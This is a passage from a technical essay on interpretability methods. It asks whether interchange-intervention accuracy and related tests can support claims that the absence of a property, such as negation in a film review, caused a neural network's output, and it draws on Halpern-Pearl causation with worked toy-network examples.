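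They also point out that the maps were hard to find, and write that even reversible networks couldn't learn them. Reversible networks did fail to learn the map for the first shape's identity, but they learned nearly perfect maps for the "match" variables and for the name task.

Testing a map on new cases can separate some real fits from empty ones. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets had different sentences but the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they found no map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

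The new cases have to differ enough from those used to fit the map, though. The maps that scored over 80% on untrained equality networks, and those that fitted the rival programs, had all passed a test on new inputs of the same kind. A test of "no negation" should therefore use new vocabulary and sentence structures, not just new sentences. Even then, two models can agree on every tested input while only one fits the causal model on other inputs, according to a comment on a LessWrong post about causal theories of interpretability. To generalize beyond the tested inputs, researchers have to assume something about how networks behave.

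Untrained networks can also serve as a formal control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same method on many randomized networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomized networks)

If a trained network scores higher than all 99 randomized networks, p is 0.01. If the trained and randomized networks all score 100%, p is 1, and the trained network's perfect score is no evidence. Most of the Pythia results with shared names would fail this control. But it only tests whether a score could come from a random network, so two rival programs could both pass it in the same trained network.

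Another option is to penalize complex maps. Researchers faced a similar problem with *probes*, classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn the property on its own. They tried measuring how much a probe can memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the information needed to describe the probe. For Pythia, researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. That map became simpler as the largest model trained. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in IIA is worth. Complexity also depends on the coordinates used, because a non-linear change of coordinates can turn a simple map into a complicated one.

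One can also keep the linear restriction and treat it as part of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is then that the network stores the presence and absence of a property in a flat subspace that the rest of the network uses. A failed linear search counts against this hypothesis. One reason to expect such a subspace is that later layers begin by multiplying activations by matrices, so they can easily use linear information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a stricter restriction in its definition of a representation, allowing only linear maps that never make a vector longer.

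## From a successful swap to a claim that an absence caused an output

Suppose a linear swap has passed every test described so far. It can set the variable to either "absent" or "present", it works on new kinds of sentences, and it removes the property's signal instead of cancelling it. The claim that a film review got a positive score because it contained no negation still goes beyond what IIA measures, because it calls one value of the variable an absence and is about one review, whereas IIA is an average over many pairs.

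### Renaming the two values

Take any high-level causal model with a two-valued variable X, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Let f be the mechanism of X, and let g be the mechanism of some variable Y that depends on X:

X = f(causes of X)

Y = g(X, other causes of Y)

Now replace X everywhere with its opposite, N = 1 − X:

N = 1 − f(causes of X)

Y = g(1 − N, other causes of Y)

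If X has the value x on the source input, N has the value 1 − x. An interchange intervention on the old model fixes X at x, so Y = g(x, …). The same intervention on the new model fixes N at 1 − x, so

Y = g(1 − (1 − x), …) = g(x, …)

Y therefore has the same value in both models, and so does every other variable that depends on X, including the output. If the experimenter intervenes on a different variable, N is still 1 − X, so the models still agree. The two models make the same prediction for every base-source pair.

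The swap in the network doesn't involve the causal model, so it gives the same output under either name. Each pair that matched the old model therefore matches the new one, and IIA is the same. DAS uses the causal model only to label its training pairs, and those labels don't change, so it learns the same subspace from the same starting point.

In the hierarchical equality task, let E₁ and E₂ be 1 if the first and second pairs match. The output is True when E₁ = E₂. If we replace E₁ with U₁, which is 1 if the first pair is unequal, the output is True when U₁ ≠ E₂. Copying the first variable from the source gives these predictions:

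| First pair in source | Second pair in base | Model with "equal" | Model with "unequal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | E₁ = 1, E₂ = 1: True | U₁ = 0, E₂ = 1: True |
| match | no match | E₁ = 1, E₂ = 0: False | U₁ = 0, E₂ = 0: False |
| no match | match | E₁ = 0, E₂ = 1: False | U₁ = 1, E₂ = 1: False |
| no match | no match | E₁ = 0, E₂ = 0: True | U₁ = 1, E₂ = 0: True |

So the perfect IIA in the first layer of the equality network is equally good evidence for the claim that the network answered False because equality was absent and the claim that it answered False because inequality was present.

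*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit a network. It treats exchanging 0 and 1 as trivial and fixes the coding by convention. This is reasonable if the two codings express the same explanation, but then that explanation doesn't include the claim that one of the values is an absence.

New inputs can help solve other naming problems. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key* that a feature's label depends on the inputs researchers compare. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, the same feature could be labelled "honesty" or "formality", and adding informal honest texts would help to decide between them. But no new input can separate X from N, because they have opposite values on every input.

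### Defaults and the dispute over omissions

Something besides a causal model's equations has to determine which value of a variable counts as the absence. Philosophers have tried using *defaults*, which are what we assume unless told otherwise. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added defaults to causal models to repair a definition of causation, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea further.

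Their motivation is that situations with the same equations can call for different verdicts. Suppose a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match, and both happen. Most people would call both causes of the fire. Now suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. If we code "no poison" as 1, the equation is the same as for the fire and both conditions again hold, but most people deny that the antidote caused the survival.

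To show that something caused an outcome, we usually describe a scenario in which the supposed cause is different and the outcome doesn't happen. Halpern and Hitchcock add that this scenario must be at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" can mean statistically common, morally or legally required, or typical of a machine that works properly.

For the unwatered flowers, the relevant scenario is one in which the neighbor waters them. Halpern and Hitchcock use its normality to explain a dispute about whether omissions are causes:

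| Position | Held by | Normality of watering | Did the neglect cause the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | lower than not watering | no |
| Omissions are genuine causes | Lewis, Schaffer | at least as high as not watering, and close to that of cool weather | yes |
| Omissions are causes in a secondary sense | Dowe, Hall | at least as high as not watering, but well below that of cool weather | yes, but the heat is a better candidate |
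| It depends on norms | McGrath | depends on what the neighbor was supposed to do | only if she was supposed to water them |

Every position has a problem. Excluding omissions as causes requires a way to tell an omission from an act, while admitting them all implies that every other neighbor also killed the flowers, including those nobody had asked for help. McGrath's view avoids this implication, but it makes causation depend on promises and expectations.

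Halpern and Hitchcock accept such dependence. They consider the equations objective once suitable variables are chosen, but they don't consider the judgment that one event caused another objective. In an experiment they describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, leaving her without one when she needs it. Only assistants are allowed to take the pens. The shortage required both acts, but people on average agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2).

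All sides of the dispute accept the same equation for the flowers. An interchange intervention tests only whether a network follows such an equation, so even a perfect IIA isn't evidence for one side over another.

We could assign defaults to a network by frequency. If 90% of sentences contain no negation, "no negation" is the normal value. But this default depends on which sentences we count, and it could be reversed in a collection of official denials. We could use the training data, which are at least part of the network's history.

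Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, if the absence of a negation is the default, a scenario with a negation is less normal than what actually happened, so the absence can't count as a cause. This is awkward because the same default would justify calling the missing negation an absence. A missing negation would count as a cause only where a negation was expected, just as McGrath holds the neighbor responsible only if she should have watered the flowers.

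Choosing the variables more carefully doesn't help much either. Halpern and Hitchcock say there is no single right choice, but a set of variables that doesn't give well-defined equations is a poor one. By that standard, X and N are equally good. We could try a more detailed variable, with the values "none", "not" and "never", and call the value without subtypes the absence. But in the equality task, a mismatch can involve any two different shapes, so it has more subtypes than a match, and this rule would make the match the absence.

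### Units at rest

The network itself may treat the two values differently. A ReLU neuron, for example, can rest at 0 whenever a property is missing.

Compare two small networks in which x is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent:

- Detector network: u = ReLU(x) and y = 1 − u
- Alarm network: u = ReLU(1 − x) and y = u

Both networks output 1 when the property is absent and 0 when it is present. Swapping u gives perfect IIA in both, whichever name we use for the variable. But when the property is absent, u is inactive in the detector network, and the output comes from the constant 1, which nothing suppresses. In the alarm network, u is active and drives the output directly. By Hesse and colleagues' inhibition criterion, only the alarm network's hidden unit encodes the absence.

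Setting u to 0 on an input without the property distinguishes the detector network, which still outputs 1, from the alarm network, whose output falls to 0. This result is more robust than most zero-ablation results because the coordinate changes a ReLU layer allows can't turn an inactive neuron into an active one or change the sign of its weights.

One could therefore say that the output depends on an absence in the detector network and on a positive signal in the alarm network. This is reasonable and describes something real in the weights, but it is a claim about only one layer. A detector that is inactive when the property is absent can inhibit a later neuron that is active when the property is absent, so the same network can be a detector at one layer and an alarm at the next. In the residual stream, where rotations and sign changes can leave the function intact, there may be no unit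 with a resting value.

### One input with two absences

Assuming the names are right, the simplest way to test whether an absence caused the output on a particular input is to restore the missing property by a swap and see whether the output changes. If it does, the absence is a *but-for cause*, meaning the output would have been different without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition that he and Judea Pearl began to develop in 2001.

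The versions can disagree when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an output O is True if property A is absent or property B is absent:

O = 1 − A × B

We can build this by reversing the answer of the AND network. In its rotated coordinates, the network then answers True when

1.282y₁ + 0.598y₂ − 1.8 < 0

where y₁ holds A and y₂ holds B. Take the input [0, 0], which lacks both properties, and restore them separately and together:

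| Property restored | y₁ | y₂ | Left-hand side | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | True |
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.52 | True |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1.20 | True |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | False |

Restoring A alone or B alone doesn't change the answer. The causal model predicts this, so these swaps count as successes and IIA is 100%. But someone who tests one property at a time might conclude that neither absence mattered, even though the network answered True only because something was missing.

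A swap with two sources solves the problem. We copy B's coordinate from one input and A's coordinate from another:

h′ = (I − P_A − P_B) h_base + P_A h_source1 + P_B h_source2

Here P_A and P_B project onto the two variables' subspaces, which must be perpendicular. We choose a second source that has B, so that B is present in every run, and vary only the first source. If the first source lacks A, the left-hand side is −1.20 and the answer is True. If it has A, the left-hand side is 0.08 and the answer is False. So the answer depends on the absence of A when B is present.

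Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition allows this kind of test. To show that the absence of A is a cause, we may set B to a value it didn't actually have, as long as the output is still True when A stays absent, whether or not we change B. The four rows of the table meet these conditions, so the absence of A is a cause, and by the same argument so is the absence of B.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. B was absent, and restoring A while B is absent changes nothing, so the absence of A is not a cause by itself. Restoring both properties changes the answer, but restoring only one does not. The two absences together are therefore a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern sees an advantage in each version. Under the 2005 version, each factor is a cause by itself, while the 2015 version distinguishes outcomes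 that needed both factors from outcomes for which either was enough.

Both verdicts follow from the same four runs of the network. The disagreement is about how to use the word "cause", and no further experiment would resolve it.

### Redundant causes and backups

Methods that change one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, as Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). Like Heimersheim and Nanda, he recommends testing in both directions. In the example, that means also writing "A absent" into the input [1, 1], which changes the answer from False to True. This shows that the absence of A can be sufficient for the answer True, but it doesn't show what role that absence played on [0, 0].

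It can also help to measure something finer than the final answer. For example, restoring A in [0, 0] leaves the answer True but moves the left-hand side from −1.80 to −0.52. Mueller expects effects in neural networks to add up like this more often than they are truly redundant. As of 2024, he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model.

Backups are better documented, as the earlier discussion of self-repair mentioned. They lead to a different verdict even if the network's answers are all the same. Suppose a main route M responds to the absence of A, and a reserve route R responds to the absence of B, but only if the main route is inactive:

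M = 1 − A

R = (1 − M) × (1 − B)

O = max(M, R)

For every combination of A and B, O is again 1 − A × B. On [0, 0], M is 1 and R is 0. If we restore A, M falls to 0, but R rises to 1 and the answer is still True. If we restore A while holding R at 0, its actual value, the answer becomes False. Under both the 2005 and the 2015 definitions, the absence of A is now a cause by itself, and the absence of B is not part of any cause.

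This has the structure of a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. An experimenter can run the corresponding test in a network by saving the backup component's activation from the ordinary run and holding the component at that value during the swap.

A causal model that contains only A, B and O can't represent the difference between a redundant cause and a backup. Halpern considers this a strength of the approach, because including variables for the routes means that we care how the outcome came about. In his version of the forest fire example, he adds variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire. Adding them turns the lightning and the match from parts of a cause into causes.

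Inferring a whole causal route by joining the results of separate swaps is also risky. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward her, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an absence may change an intermediate variable, and that variable may change the output, while the absence makes no difference to the output. Mueller thinks this will be common in networks except at bottlenecks that all the relevant information has to pass through. The whole route from the absence to the output therefore needs its own test.

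### Several explanations of one network

If the verdict depends on the causal model, we would like only one model to fit the network. Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one does, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for ways to match the variables of two XOR algorithms to the activations of groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

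The problem became worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

These counts leave out simple renaming, so the explanations differ in substance. For example, XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On an input with only A, the first formula lets us say that the output is true partly because "both" is absent, while the second lets us say that it is true because "A without B" is present.

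The absence of B is still a but-for cause under either formula, because adding B makes the output false. Claims about properties of the input are therefore safer than claims about intermediate variables, which depend more on the choice between explanations. Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks and simple logical tasks, and they leave open whether language models have as many competing explanations. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

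### Whether the explanation covers the input

A causal model can fit a network well on average but not on the input in question. To find the inputs on which an explanation holds, Li and colleagues look for large groups of interchangeable inputs (described earlier) in which swaps work in both directions for at least 98% of pairs. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

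They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, which had to read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answer a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in the middle. Among the inputs that the classifier selected using dictionary features, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98%.

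A claim about a question on the second statement therefore has much better support than the same claim about the fifth.

However, it matters which swaps a successful group contains. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within the group of English-speaking cities and within the group of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so it can succeed even if the subspace holds no information about language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. Likewise, a group is useful for testing absence only if some of the swaps within it should change the output.

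### What would have happened on this input

Joshi and colleagues object to single-case claims on more general grounds. They separate three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pearl's method for answering the last kind has three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to infer the background factors in that case.
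2. Change the variable of interest.
3. Work out the result while keeping the background factors fixed.

In their view, DAS doesn't follow these steps. It tests a regularity across pairs of inputs, and researchers who describe the result as a fact about one input need to justify what they held fixed. Joshi and colleagues used language models to help classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence.

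The objection is less serious for neural networks than for most other systems. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered without a drug can't observe all the background factors. In a network, we can fix the input and any random numbers used to choose the output, so running it from the altered state h′ gives exactly what it would have output from that state.

But "if the state had been h′" isn't the same as "if the property had been present", because the answer can depend on which source supplies the property. This happened with neuron h₁ in the original AND network. For the base [0, 1], copying the neuron from [1, 0] made the output True, but copying it from [1, 1] didn't. The two sources gave the same answer only on the rotated line.

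For the positive film review, we should therefore copy "negation present" from many other reviews and count how often the score changes. If it changes every time, the choice of source doesn't matter among the reviews we tried. If it changes 60% of the time, the subspace may carry something besides negation, or the effect may depend on the kind of negation we copy.

We can also add "not" to the review's text and run the network normally. This edit needs no subspace, but it may change more than the negation, while the swap leaves the text unchanged. If both make the score negative, two tests with different weaknesses support the claim that this review's score depended on the absence of negation. If only the edit does, the network may be using a route outside the subspace or responding to something else about the new sentence.
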